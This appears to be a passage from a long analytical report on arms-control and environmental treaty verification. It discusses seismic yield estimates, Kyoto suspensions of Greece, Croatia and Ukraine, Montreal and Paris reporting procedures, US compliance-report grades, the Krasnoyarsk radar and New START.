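In the 1970s and 1980s, American analysts estimated Soviet yields mainly from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. If 95 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, most estimates for a test at exactly the legal limit of 150 kilotons will lie between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the method has no overall bias, half of them will be above the limit. A state that carried out ten such tests in one year would, on average, appear to break the limit five times, so allowing for one or two breaches does not solve the problem.

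An analyst who wants only a 5 per cent risk of accusing a state over a lawful 150-kiloton test should set the alarm level at an estimate of about 268 kilotons. At that level, the analyst would miss a 300-kiloton test, twice the limit, more than a third of the time. The plutonium plant involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. If the uncertainty fell to a factor of 1.3, the alarm level would fall to about 187 kilotons, and the analyst would almost always detect a 300-kiloton test.

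Looking only at the largest estimate makes a false alarm more likely. With ten lawful tests at the limit, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one estimate exceeds 268 kilotons. Looking at the whole set is better, since random errors should scatter the estimates on both sides of the true yields.

But the whole set can be wrong in the same direction. The hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more of the seismic waves' energy than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore registered as larger at distant stations than one of equal yield in Nevada. Analysts who applied a formula based on Nevada had to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitudes, and they disagreed about its size.

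A small error in the correction can greatly change the estimated yield. Seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 when the yield increases tenfold. If the correction is 0.15 magnitude units too small, the estimated yield will be almost 60 per cent too high, and a typical 150-kiloton test will be estimated at 238 kilotons. About nine in ten lawful tests at the limit would then appear to exceed it.

### The American allegation and the seismologists' reply

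Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Until then, their legal duty was the more general one in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, not to defeat the object and purpose of a treaty they had signed. One test slightly above 150 kilotons would hardly have done that, though a long series of much larger tests might have.

American estimates put several Soviet tests well above the limit. In January 1984, President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely" violation of legal obligations under the treaty. His administration repeated the charge in later reports. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a Reagan-era critique from the Heritage Foundation, explained that judgments about violations rested on interpreting signals received thousands of miles away. It reported that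 the administration would not support ratification unless Moscow accepted better verification, although the United States continued to observe the limit.

Many seismologists thought the problem lay in the correction for geology. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey argued in 1982 that, with the right formula, none of the Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons, though several came close. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which reportedly lowered its estimates by about a fifth. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

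This evidence makes the charge of repeated large violations look wrong. It cannot rule out an occasional test slightly above the limit, since no seismic method of the time could distinguish 150 kilotons from 160 at that distance. But the understanding of the 1970s might have covered such a test if it was accidental.

The two sides could have reduced the uncertainty earlier. Under the treaty's original protocol, each was to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of some past tests, which seismologists could use to calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due to begin only after ratification, and the Reagan administration would not ratify without better verification, so the lack of this data helped keep the treaty unratified.

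The administration reasonably replied that calibration data would be another Soviet declaration. A government that wanted to test above the limit could understate the yields of its calibration tests, which would lead seismologists to underestimate later explosions. Somebody therefore had to measure at least one Soviet yield independently.

### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists helped measure an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

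The American team used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it gets shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can work out the yield from its speed. Both sides also recorded the explosions at seismic stations. The Semipalatinsk test therefore gave seismologists a Soviet explosion whose yield foreigners had measured on site, which they had lacked before.

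On-site measurement requires foreign teams to work close to a weapon test, and it is less reliable for small explosions. Several seismologists had argued that after a few calibration tests, distant stations could measure the rest, but the Reagan administration preferred to measure large tests directly.

The new protocol, which the two presidents signed in June 1990, combined the methods. The testing state had to announce its tests in advance. If the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion on site and use three designated seismic stations on the testing state's territory. If it was above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the rock. The lower triggers mattered because a right to inspect only tests above 150 kilotons would have covered only tests the treaty already banned.

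The triggers depended on the yield the testing state declared, so a government could still try to avoid inspection by declaring a large test as a small one. This would carry considerable risk, because analysts using data from distant seismic stations might mistake a 170-kiloton test for one of 140 kilotons but would not easily mistake it for one of 30.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that ratification had to wait for an agreement on verification. After the two countries agreed on a verification protocol, the US Senate approved the treaty without opposition, and it entered into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test that October, so American teams never used the protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

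## Inadequate national reports under the Kyoto, Montreal and Paris agreements

Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, an industrialised country could lose access to emissions trading if expert reviewers had to raise its reported emissions by more than 7 per cent in a single year. Nobody had to prove that the country had lied, or that its breach was material under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Montreal Protocol and Paris Agreement committees also handle missing or inadequate reports without asking about intent, but they rely more on assistance than penalties.

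### How a poor inventory led to suspension under Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of most industrialised countries in 2008–2012. Each country received a fixed number of allowances, its "assigned amount", and could sell those it did not need. A country that understated its emissions would seem to have allowances to spare. If it sold them, the buyers would be covering real emissions with allowances that the seller needed for its own.

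Each country submitted an inventory of its emissions every April. A team of international experts checked whether the inventory was complete and followed the agreed methods, and the country could explain or correct any problem they found. If it left a doubtful estimate uncorrected, the reviewers could replace the estimate with a deliberately high figure, called an adjustment. The adjusted figure then counted towards the country's limit, so a government could not expect to gain by leaving out a source that the reviewers knew about.

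If a problem with a mandatory requirement remained unresolved, the reviewers recorded a "question of implementation" in their report, and the Protocol's Compliance Committee took over. The committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice and help, and an enforcement branch, which decided whether countries met the requirements for trading. In a trading case, the enforcement branch received written arguments, consulted experts and held a hearing if the country asked for one. It then issued a preliminary finding, let the country reply and made a final decision. A country that lost had to submit a plan to fix the problem within three months, and could not trade until the branch was satisfied.

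Suspending a country's access to emissions trading is different from suspending a treaty. Under the rules in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), a country could trade only if it met certain conditions, such as having a working national system for estimating emissions. A country that failed a condition lost the advantage of trading, but it and the other parties still had to keep to their emissions limits.

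A country suspended from emissions trading under the Kyoto Protocol could have argued that the suspension was not legally binding. Article 18 required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, but the parties adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision. The argument would have been of limited use, though, because the trading rules separately made eligibility a condition of trading.

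### The numerical tests

Decision 15/CMP.1, which the parties adopted in 2005, lists five ways in which a country could fail the reporting condition for trading:

- It submitted its inventory more than six weeks late.
- It gave no estimate for a source that had made up at least 7 per cent of its emissions in the last reviewed inventory to include that source.
- Adjustments raised its total for any one year by more than 7 per cent.
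- The percentages for all the years reviewed so far added up to more than 20.
- Reviewers adjusted the same key source, accounting for at least 2 per cent of emissions, three years running. A country escaped this test if it had asked the facilitative branch for help before 2008 and was receiving it.

None of the tests mentions intent. The exception in the last one, which benefits a government that admits a weakness early, is about as close as they come to a test of good faith.

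Suppose reviewers adjust different parts of a country's inventory each year, with these results:

| Year | Submitted total (million tonnes) | Adjusted total (million tonnes) | Increase | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 106.0 | 6% | 6 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 105.0 | 5% | 11 |
| 3 | 98.0 | 102.9 | 5% | 16 |
| 4 | 96.0 | 100.8 | 5% | 21 |

The country stays below 7 per cent every year but fails in the fourth, when the sum passes 20. It could have failed in the third if the reviewers had adjusted the same key source each time.

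A country that repeatedly understates its emissions by a moderate amount fails the cumulative test, but one that does so by a small amount passes. An increase of 4 per cent in all five years adds up to exactly 20, still within the limit. A gap of 3 per cent, as in the example of the 30,000 undeclared chips, would pass every year. But passing the tests did not make an estimate correct, and reviewers could still replace it.

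### Greece, Croatia and Ukraine

In the three cases below, Greece and Ukraine lost access because of weaknesses in their national systems, and Croatia because of a legal dispute over its allowances. The percentages did not decide any of these cases.

In 2007, Greece moved the technical work on its greenhouse gas inventory from a contractor to its environment ministry. The reviewers arrived during this change. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), they could not establish who was responsible for what, or whether the old team had passed on its knowledge. They also had no chance to meet the staff who were taking over. The inventory due in April 2007 arrived in November. By early 2008, Greece had given part of the work to another contractor.

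Greece replied that the review had taken place during a transitional period and that its new system was much better. The enforcement branch acknowledged the progress but wanted reviewers to inspect the new system in Greece first. Greece had met the 15 April deadline for its next inventory, but the branch said that this did not by itself show that the system worked. It suspended Greece on 17 April 2008, by eight votes to one. Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* described the ruling as the first of its kind since the Protocol entered into force in 2005.

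The enforcement branch doubted whether Greece could keep producing reliable emissions figures each time the people responsible changed. Its finding did not depend on an error in the figures.

Reviewers visited Greece and reported in October 2008 that the new system was fully operational. Ministry staff would stay involved throughout the contractor's five-year contract, the ministry had named substitutes to cover staff turnover, and it would keep its own archive. Greece regained access on 13 November after almost seven months, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008).

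Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country's allowances depended on its emissions in a base year. Croatia's was 1990, when it was still part of Yugoslavia. It emitted 31.7 million tonnes that year, but argued that this figure was misleadingly low because much of its electricity had come from power plants in other Yugoslav republics. In 2006, the parties to the UNFCCC, Kyoto's parent treaty, allowed it to add 3.5 million tonnes to the figure. Croatia then used the higher figure to calculate its Kyoto allowances. Its limit was 95 per cent of the base-year level for each of five years, so the addition increased its allowances by about 16.6 million tonnes.

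The reviewers objected that the 2006 decision did not apply to Kyoto, and the enforcement branch agreed in November 2009. The UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) sets out Croatia's arguments. Croatia said that the two treaties should be read together in light of their shared purpose. It also complained of unequal treatment, because Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had received similar flexibility under the parent treaty and had been able to use it under Kyoto. The branch had answered that securing equal treatment was outside its mandate.

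Croatia applied the wrong rule and therefore reported the wrong figure, even though it hid nothing and its complaint about unequal treatment may well have been fair.

Appeals went to the annual meeting of the parties, which could override the enforcement branch only by a three-quarters majority. The branch's decision stood during an appeal. The 2010 meeting did not finish considering Croatia's appeal, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. That December, Croatia wrote to the secretariat accepting the reviewers' figures. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012), Croatia regained access in February 2012, more than two years after losing it.

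Ukraine had the more ordinary problem of not collecting enough data. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2011) describes many gaps in the inventory Ukraine submitted in 2010. The worst concerned land and forests, where Ukraine could not reliably identify the areas it had to report on. It had also been slow to answer the reviewers' questions and had not acted on several recommendations from earlier reviews.

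Ukraine explained that the economic crisis had delayed funding for research and that it had prioritized other parts of the inventory. It attributed its late answers to "miscommunications" and denied intending to withhold information. It asked the enforcement branch either to wait for a review visit planned for 10–15 October 2011 or to send the case to the facilitative branch.

The enforcement branch refused both requests and suspended Ukraine on 12 October, while the review visit was under way. It said referral to the facilitative branch was inappropriate as long as Ukraine had not met mandatory requirements, and that it could not give a former communist economy more time unless the parties as a whole had allowed this.

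The visiting reviewers reported in January 2012 that Ukraine's system now performed its required functions. Some planned improvements, including a digital land database, would not be complete until 2013, so the enforcement branch asked two of the reviewers whether this mattered. They replied that the remaining steps would improve the data but were not necessary for compliance. Ukraine regained access on 9 March, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012).

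### Data reports under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol requires each party to report every year how much of each ozone-depleting substance it produced, imported and exported. The secretariat compares these figures with the party's limits and passes problems to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties. The committee works mainly from the governments' own figures, so it can miss secret factories like those behind the CFC-11 emissions.

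Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a case can begin in three ways. A party with doubts about another party's compliance can write to the secretariat with supporting information. The secretariat can raise a problem itself. Most unusually, a party can report its own failure if it believes it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

In 2025, Israel reported that it had exceeded its limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). The Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* records that it consumed 4.33 tonnes in 2024, weighted by their potential to damage ozone, against a limit of 1.6. Israel said it was working on a plan to return to compliance but had not had time to submit it. The committee noted the explanation and the plan. Although Israel had far exceeded its limit, its report was useful because it gave the committee an accurate figure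 to act on.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* gives three possible responses, in increasing order of severity: assistance, including help with collecting and reporting data; formal cautions; and suspension of specific rights and privileges, such as those concerning trade or funding. Under the list, any suspension must follow the general international rules on suspending treaties, so it presumably requires a material breach under Article 60. The parties often mention suspension as a warning but have relied mainly on assistance and cautions.

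Parties can also use assistance to put pressure on a government. In 1995, Russia told the other parties that it could not phase out CFCs on time. The other parties supported international funding for the phase-out but made payments depend partly on Russia resolving any reporting problems with the committee. They also recommended limits on Russia's exports, to which Russia objected.

A party that does not file its annual report breaches the Montreal Protocol even if it produced and imported no controlled substances. The annual meeting typically names the parties whose data are missing and treats them as non-compliant until the data arrive. This response is mild, but it means that governments cannot expect a failure to report to go unnoticed.

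Correcting a party's baseline is more delicate than correcting other data because the party's later limits are percentages of the baseline. For HCFCs, developing countries' baseline is their average consumption in 2009 and 2010, and they had to cut consumption to 67.5 per cent below that baseline by 2025.

Suppose a country reported 100 tonnes for each baseline year, so that its limit for 2025 was 32.5 tonnes. It consumed 36 tonnes that year and was in breach. If it later finds old customs records showing that it consumed 120 tonnes in each baseline year, its limit for 2025 rises to 39 tonnes and it is no longer in breach.

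A government may submit the new figure in good faith, but one in trouble over compliance has an obvious motive to find records that support it. Since 2003, the parties have therefore required a country seeking a new baseline to explain why the old data were wrong and the new data are right, and to document how it collected and checked the data. The committee can then judge the evidence for the correction without deciding whether the original error was innocent.

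### The Paris committee and late reports

The Paris Agreement's procedure is weaker. Its Article 15 committee cannot impose penalties or sanctions, and the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes it as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can hold discussions with a government, help it find support, recommend an action plan or issue findings of fact.

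The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can take up a missing report on its own initiative, but it needs the government's consent to discuss a poor one, even if the report has "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the agreed rules. A government that submits no report can therefore face questions that it could refuse if it had submitted a very bad one.

The parties' first transparency reports, which cover their emissions and their progress on climate plans, were due by the end of 2024. The least developed countries and small island states could report at their discretion. C2ES (2026), an American climate think tank, gives a figure of 208 failures to meet mandatory procedural duties that the committee found in 2025, including missing reports and missing climate plans. About 59 cases were still pending in August 2026. (C2ES refers to 208 parties, but the Agreement has only 194,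 so these are probably cases.)

By July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties with a firm duty to report had submitted the required information, according to the *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) of the Paris Agreement's compliance committee (PAICC). The other 14 had still not done so a year and a half after the deadline. The committee wrote to governments that had missed the dates they promised, and had a guide prepared on the help available.

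Twelve parties had failed to submit a climate plan, a transparency report or both, and had not answered any of the committee's letters. The members disagreed about whether to name them, and decided to invite the twelve to a consultation at the September meeting and to discuss then whether the annual report should name them. Under the Montreal Protocol, such parties would probably have been named in a public decision much earlier.

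The committee had made even less progress on the quality of reports. By July 2026 it had considered 43 expert reviews but had not yet agreed on criteria for "significant" and "persistent" inconsistencies. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so governments may well file them before the committee agrees on those criteria.

### Whether inadequate reporting calls for help or penalties

The American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states generally try to keep their treaties. They attributed most failures to ambiguous language, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time large changes take. They concluded that treaty bodies should clarify the rules, make states' conduct visible and help states that are struggling, rather than rely on sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and rarely suited to the problem. This is often called the managerial view.

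The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance might mean only that treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Parties usually have more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger penalties. On this view, the success of gentle methods in undemanding treaties does not show that they would work in demanding ones.

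The causes of the three Kyoto cases fit the managerial view well. Greece mishandled a change of staff, Croatia relied on a disputed reading of the rules, and Ukraine lacked data and money. The enforcement branch did not accuse any of them of deceit.

The outcomes of these cases give some support to the enforcement view. Ukraine had left recommendations from earlier reviews unaddressed, but it improved its inventory substantially once it risked losing access to trading, a serious risk because it had a large surplus of allowances to sell. The suspension cannot have caused most of the improvement, because the successful review visit took place in the same week as the suspension, but the threat may have helped. Croatia is weaker evidence for penalties, since it took just over two years to accept the reviewers' figures.

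Penalties also work only on a government that wants to stay in the treaty. Canada, which was far above its Kyoto limit, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and the enforcement branch could have done little to stop it.

The Paris figures are harder to interpret. By July 2026, 88 per cent of the parties with a firm duty to report had done so, some of them late, although they faced no threat of sanctions. This is probably consistent with the argument made by Downs and his colleagues, because filing a report costs far less than cutting emissions. Some of the twelve governments that have neither reported nor answered a letter may lack the staff to compile an inventory, but that does not explain their failure to reply.

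*New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* links the legitimacy of the newer procedures to their reliance on facilitation and their exclusion of radical measures such as suspending a party's rights. States may accept scrutiny more readily if it cannot lead to punishment. The Montreal Protocol suggests that treaties can combine facilitation with such measures, since it offers help first but keeps suspension available. Kyoto's exception for countries that had asked for help early combined the two in a similar way.

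None of these cases shows how to deal with a government that lies competently. Expert reviewers notice missing sources, wrong methods and staff who cannot answer questions. They are much less likely to notice that the data in a complete, well-documented inventory are invented. The cases that reach a compliance committee will therefore tend to involve incapacity rather than deceit, even if deceit is fairly common.

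## How US compliance reports separate violations from concerns

Since 1984 the US government has reported to Congress on whether other states are keeping their arms control agreements. Its current reports use "violation" when officials have determined that a breach happened, and "compliance concern" when they suspect a breach but are not sure. The distinction depends only on how certain officials are, not on how serious the breach is or whether the state meant to commit it.

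### Who writes the report and what it must cover

Section 2593a of title 22 of the US Code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, requires the President to send the compliance report to six congressional committees by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares it, but the Director of National Intelligence must concur. The Secretary must also consult the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the most senior US military officer, and the heads of the defense and energy departments.

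The report must identify every open question about other states' compliance, and must do so in unclassified form as far as practicable. The supporting intelligence can go in classified annexes. Later reports must keep discussing a significant issue until it is resolved. If the President misses the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June.

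Congress requires a separate assessment of how serious compliance problems are. For each agreement with compliance questions, the report must assess any damage to US security and recommend a response. It must also include a "net assessment of the aggregate military significance" of violations, but only those that involve "material noncompliance" with commitments to the United States on preventing the spread of nuclear explosives. The section does not define "material".

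A finding of violation leaves open whether the breach is material under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. In July 2014, the State Department found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. In December, Congress ordered a further report on several questions, including whether the violation was a material breach.

### What counts as a violation or a concern

In the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), a violation is any act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's obligations under an agreement. There is a compliance concern if the government has reason to believe that a state may not have complied, but factual or legal uncertainty has prevented a determination. (For commitments that are not legally binding, the report refers to "adherence" instead.)

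Suppose the United States suspects that another party to the chip treaty has left 30,000 chips out of its declaration. The uncertainty could be factual, for example if sales records suggest that the chips entered the country but nobody has seen them there. It could also be legal, if inspectors have counted the chips but the treaty does not make clear whether it covers chips awaiting repair. The United States would report a concern in either case. Once it concluded that the chips were in the country and that the treaty covered them, it would report a violation, even if a clerk had honestly miscounted.

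The same finding can cover very different conduct. The State Department finds North Korea in violation of its nuclear safeguards obligations and Russia in non-compliance for refusing to hold meetings of a treaty commission.

The State Department notes that violations may give rise to international legal remedies, while it tries to resolve concerns through diplomacy where possible. This distinction fits the law on countermeasures, which requires an actual breach.

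The April 2025 edition appears to be the latest public one as of early October 2026, so there is no sign that the definitions have changed. The next edition was due by 15 April, but delays are not unusual. The 2012 edition came out in August and the 2014 edition in July.

### The finer grades of the 1980s

President Ronald Reagan set up a senior group on compliance in 1982, and Congress then asked him for a report, according to his January 1984 message (White House, 1984). That first report covered seven issues, which Reagan later summarised in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* as "violations or probable violations".

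The reports of the 1980s used more grades of certainty than today's. The first report called a new Soviet radar "almost certainly" a violation. It described the evidence on Soviet nuclear tests above 150 kilotons as ambiguous and called them a "likely" violation. By late 1985 the labels also included "highly probable" and "potential" violations.

These grades let readers distinguish a strong suspicion from a weak one. A "compliance concern" could mean a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of a breach. But a label such as "likely violation" is still an accusation, and it can do lasting damage if the evidence later weakens, as it did with the nuclear tests.

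The many grades also gave politicians something to lobby for. In 1985 the Republican senator Steve Symms asked Reagan, in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, to upgrade one "highly probable" violation and one "potential" violation to plain violations. He argued that the Soviet Union had admitted that its air-defence missiles could also be used against ballistic missiles. New evidence is a good reason to change a grade of certainty, but Symms also wanted the new findings made public before Reagan's summit with the Soviet leader, and the summit's date had no bearing on whether a violation had occurred.

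### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The radar that the first report had called an almost certain violation was the clearest one of that period. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defence against ballistic missiles. Such a defence needs large radars, which take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that the construction of an illegal one would give the other side years of warning.

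In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. The USSR delegation (1988) repeated this explanation.

Officials in Washington disagreed about what the radar was for. Twenty senators told Reagan that its power and its position near missile bases suggested it would direct a defense against incoming missiles. CIA director William Webster thought the Soviet Union probably needed to fill a gap in its early-warning coverage and had built inland because the land at the country's edge was wasteland. His explanation was less alarming, but it did not make the radar legal, because the treaty prohibited early-warning radars that far inland.

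### Whether to call it a material breach

On 6 July 1988 Reagan met his advisers to discuss whether to declare the radar a material breach. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he began by saying that everyone agreed it was a serious violation of a central element of the treaty.

The national security adviser, Colin Powell, asked whether there were grounds to call the radar a material breach and, separately, whether the United States should do so. The briefing paper sent with Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* gave the Vienna Convention's definition of material breach and the American Law Institute's stricter one. Most of the advisers thought the radar met the test, but the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not.

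General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, argued that there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on. Max Kampelman of the State Department said its legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, agreed. The other side replied that the treaty restricted the building of such radars to preserve warning time, and that construction had already used up some of that time. This is the better argument, because building the radar at that location broke the rule whether or not it was switched on.

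The Soviet Union had stopped construction in October 1987, and the State Department counted this in its favour. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and then climbs out, having already committed a crime. Stopping work kept the violation from getting worse, but the Soviet Union still had to take down what it had built.

Kampelman objected mainly on political grounds. He said the "magic words" "material breach" would signal an intention to leave the treaty, which almost nobody in the room wanted to do. Paul Nitze, also of the State Department, feared that the Soviet Union would use the Vienna Convention's dispute procedures to tie up the United States in disputes for years. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci answered that verification was worthless without compliance, and that if Reagan did not declare a material breach, no later president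 would.

According to the briefing paper, the United States could wait to declare a material breach because it needed to do so only if it wanted to suspend some or all of the treaty. No agency had proposed suspension, and the United States could already make any military response that the treaty allowed.

In a 43-minute meeting, Meese said both that the question was not a political issue and that it was. Both statements make some sense if one separates Powell's two questions: whether the breach was material, which was a question of law and fact, and whether to declare it, which was a political choice.

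Reagan never declared the radar a material breach. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) called it "a significant violation of a central element of the ABM Treaty" and described the rules it broke as "essential provisions". Those phrases cover nearly all of Article 60's definition of a material breach, but the statement said only that the United States would "have to consider" declaring one. In December the White House (1988) again reserved the right to declare a material breach and refused to conclude new strategic arms agreements until the Soviet Union corrected the violation.

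Two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that his government viewed the radar as a "serious breach" and had no time to change that to a "Material Breach", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation of ABM". He said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling had begun by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

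The outcome gives some support to the State Department's position, since the United States got the radar removed without declaring a material breach. It is unclear how much American pressure contributed, because Gorbachev was also changing Soviet policy in many other areas. But the US refusal to sign new arms agreements gave him a practical reason to act, which calling the violation a material breach might not have done.

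In the INF case, the United States declared a material breach only when it was preparing to leave the treaty, more than four years after finding a violation. Russia had deployed the missile in the meantime, so the violation had also become more serious. Even so, the two cases suggest that Kampelman was right about what the words signal.

### Firm findings and one concern under New START

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. To check this, each side declared its numbers twice a year, notified the other when missiles moved in or out of service, and allowed inspections. An inspector could choose one missile at a base and see how many warheads it carried.

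The table compares the US findings for 2022, as the Arms Control Association reported them, with those for 2024 in the State Department's January 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*.

| Russia's duty | Finding for 2022 | Finding for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow inspections | Non-compliance | Non-compliance |
| Hold meetings of the treaty's commission | Non-compliance | Non-compliance |
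| Send notifications | No finding of non-compliance | Non-compliance |
| Update its data twice a year | No finding of non-compliance | Non-compliance |
| Discuss and agree on exchanging missile-test data | No finding of non-compliance | Non-compliance |
| Deploy no more than 1,550 warheads | Concern | "Serious compliance concern" |

In August 2022 Russia barred inspections, which both sides had paused during the pandemic, and complained that resuming them would give the United States an unfair advantage. It relied on a clause that allows temporary exemptions for particular facilities. The United States replied that Russia had identified no conditions at any facility that would justify an exemption. In November Russia called off a commission meeting a day before it was due to begin.

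In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States told Russia in March that the suspension was legally invalid, so every duty still applied. The later findings are so firm because the United States knew it had received no data and, once it had rejected the suspension, had little left to determine.

Compliance with the warhead limit was harder to judge. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit. The United States thought that Russia was probably still within the limit at the end of that year, but could not confirm that it had stayed within it all year.

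By 2024 the United States had gone more than a year without new data. The State Department had high confidence that Russia had not far exceeded the limits, but thought Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it "by a small number" at times.

Russia could easily have exceeded the limit. If it had 1,549 warheads in service, returning one missile with four warheads from storage to its silo would have raised the total to 1,553. A Russian commander might have done this for routine reasons, and satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. Inspections and data would have reduced uncertainty about the exact number, but the State Department accepted that they would not have eliminated it.

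Russia's refusal to allow inspections made it harder for the United States to prove a breach of the warhead limit, but the refusal was itself a breach that was easy to prove. A chip treaty would likewise need to make allowing inspections a separate duty. Otherwise, a government could hide its chips and turn inspectors away, and the other parties would have only a concern to report.

The word "serious" in the finding for 2024 could mean either that a breach was more likely than in 2022 or that it would matter more. Elsewhere in the report, the State Department assessed how much Russia's non-compliance mattered, as the Senate had required when it approved the treaty, and did not determine that the non-compliance threatened US national security. None of the department's findings describes the breaches as material.

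### The American countermeasures

In 2023, the United States responded to Russia's breaches with four countermeasures. It withheld its twice-yearly data, its notifications about missiles and launchers, and its missile-test data. It also stopped facilitating Russian inspections, revoking the inspectors' visas and the clearance for their aircraft.

The State Department maintained that these steps met the customary law requirements of prior notice, proportionality and reversibility. The United States offered to reverse the steps if Russia returned to compliance. Proportionality was fairly easy to defend because each step roughly matched something Russia had stopped doing. Reversibility is more doubtful for the withheld notifications, which are of little use if they arrive late.

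The United States did not include the warhead limit in its countermeasures and said it was still within the limit. This was consistent with its findings, since it had established that Russia was withholding data but only suspected that Russia had too many warheads. The United States also kept notifying Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which reduced the risk that Russia would mistake a test for an attack.

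The countermeasures did not bring Russia back into compliance. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on either side's deployed strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia had offered to keep to the central limits informally for a year, but the United States did not formally respond. Russia remains responsible for its earlier breaches, but the duty to allow inspections ended with the treaty, so the public may never learn whether Russia exceeded 1,550 warheads in 2024.

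### Whether the reports are too vague, too lenient or too political

Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called the 2012 US compliance report "an exercise in ambiguity" because it reached so few firm conclusions. They preferred the 2005 edition, which was about three times as long. But they suggested that the United States might lack the satellites and other intelligence it needed to reach conclusions. If so, a longer report would not have helped much, and firmer conclusions could have been wrong.

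Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, argues that the State Department is too lenient because it negotiates the treaties it then assesses. One of her examples is hard for the department to defend. In February 2023, a month after the department had found Russia in non-compliance with New START, its under secretary for arms control said that "we're not seeing any evidence that Russia is in noncompliance".

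Dodge wants a different agency to assess compliance. That might help, but the record does not show a simple bias. Until 1999 the law gave the main responsibility for the report to the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate body that also took part in negotiations. In the 1988 debate its director, who was about to lead the American delegation at the treaty review, wanted to declare a material breach, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. The Director of National Intelligence, who is outside the State Department but still answers to the President, must now concur.

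Dodge also objects to the phrase "a small number", since the United States could no longer inspect Russian missiles. The State Department's estimate is still plausible, because remote monitoring might reveal a large increase, for example if Russia put many more missiles or submarines into service. But the public report does not give the evidence for the estimate and refers readers to a classified annex. Dodge overstates the report's finding that Russia may have exceeded the limit by writing as if it definitely had.

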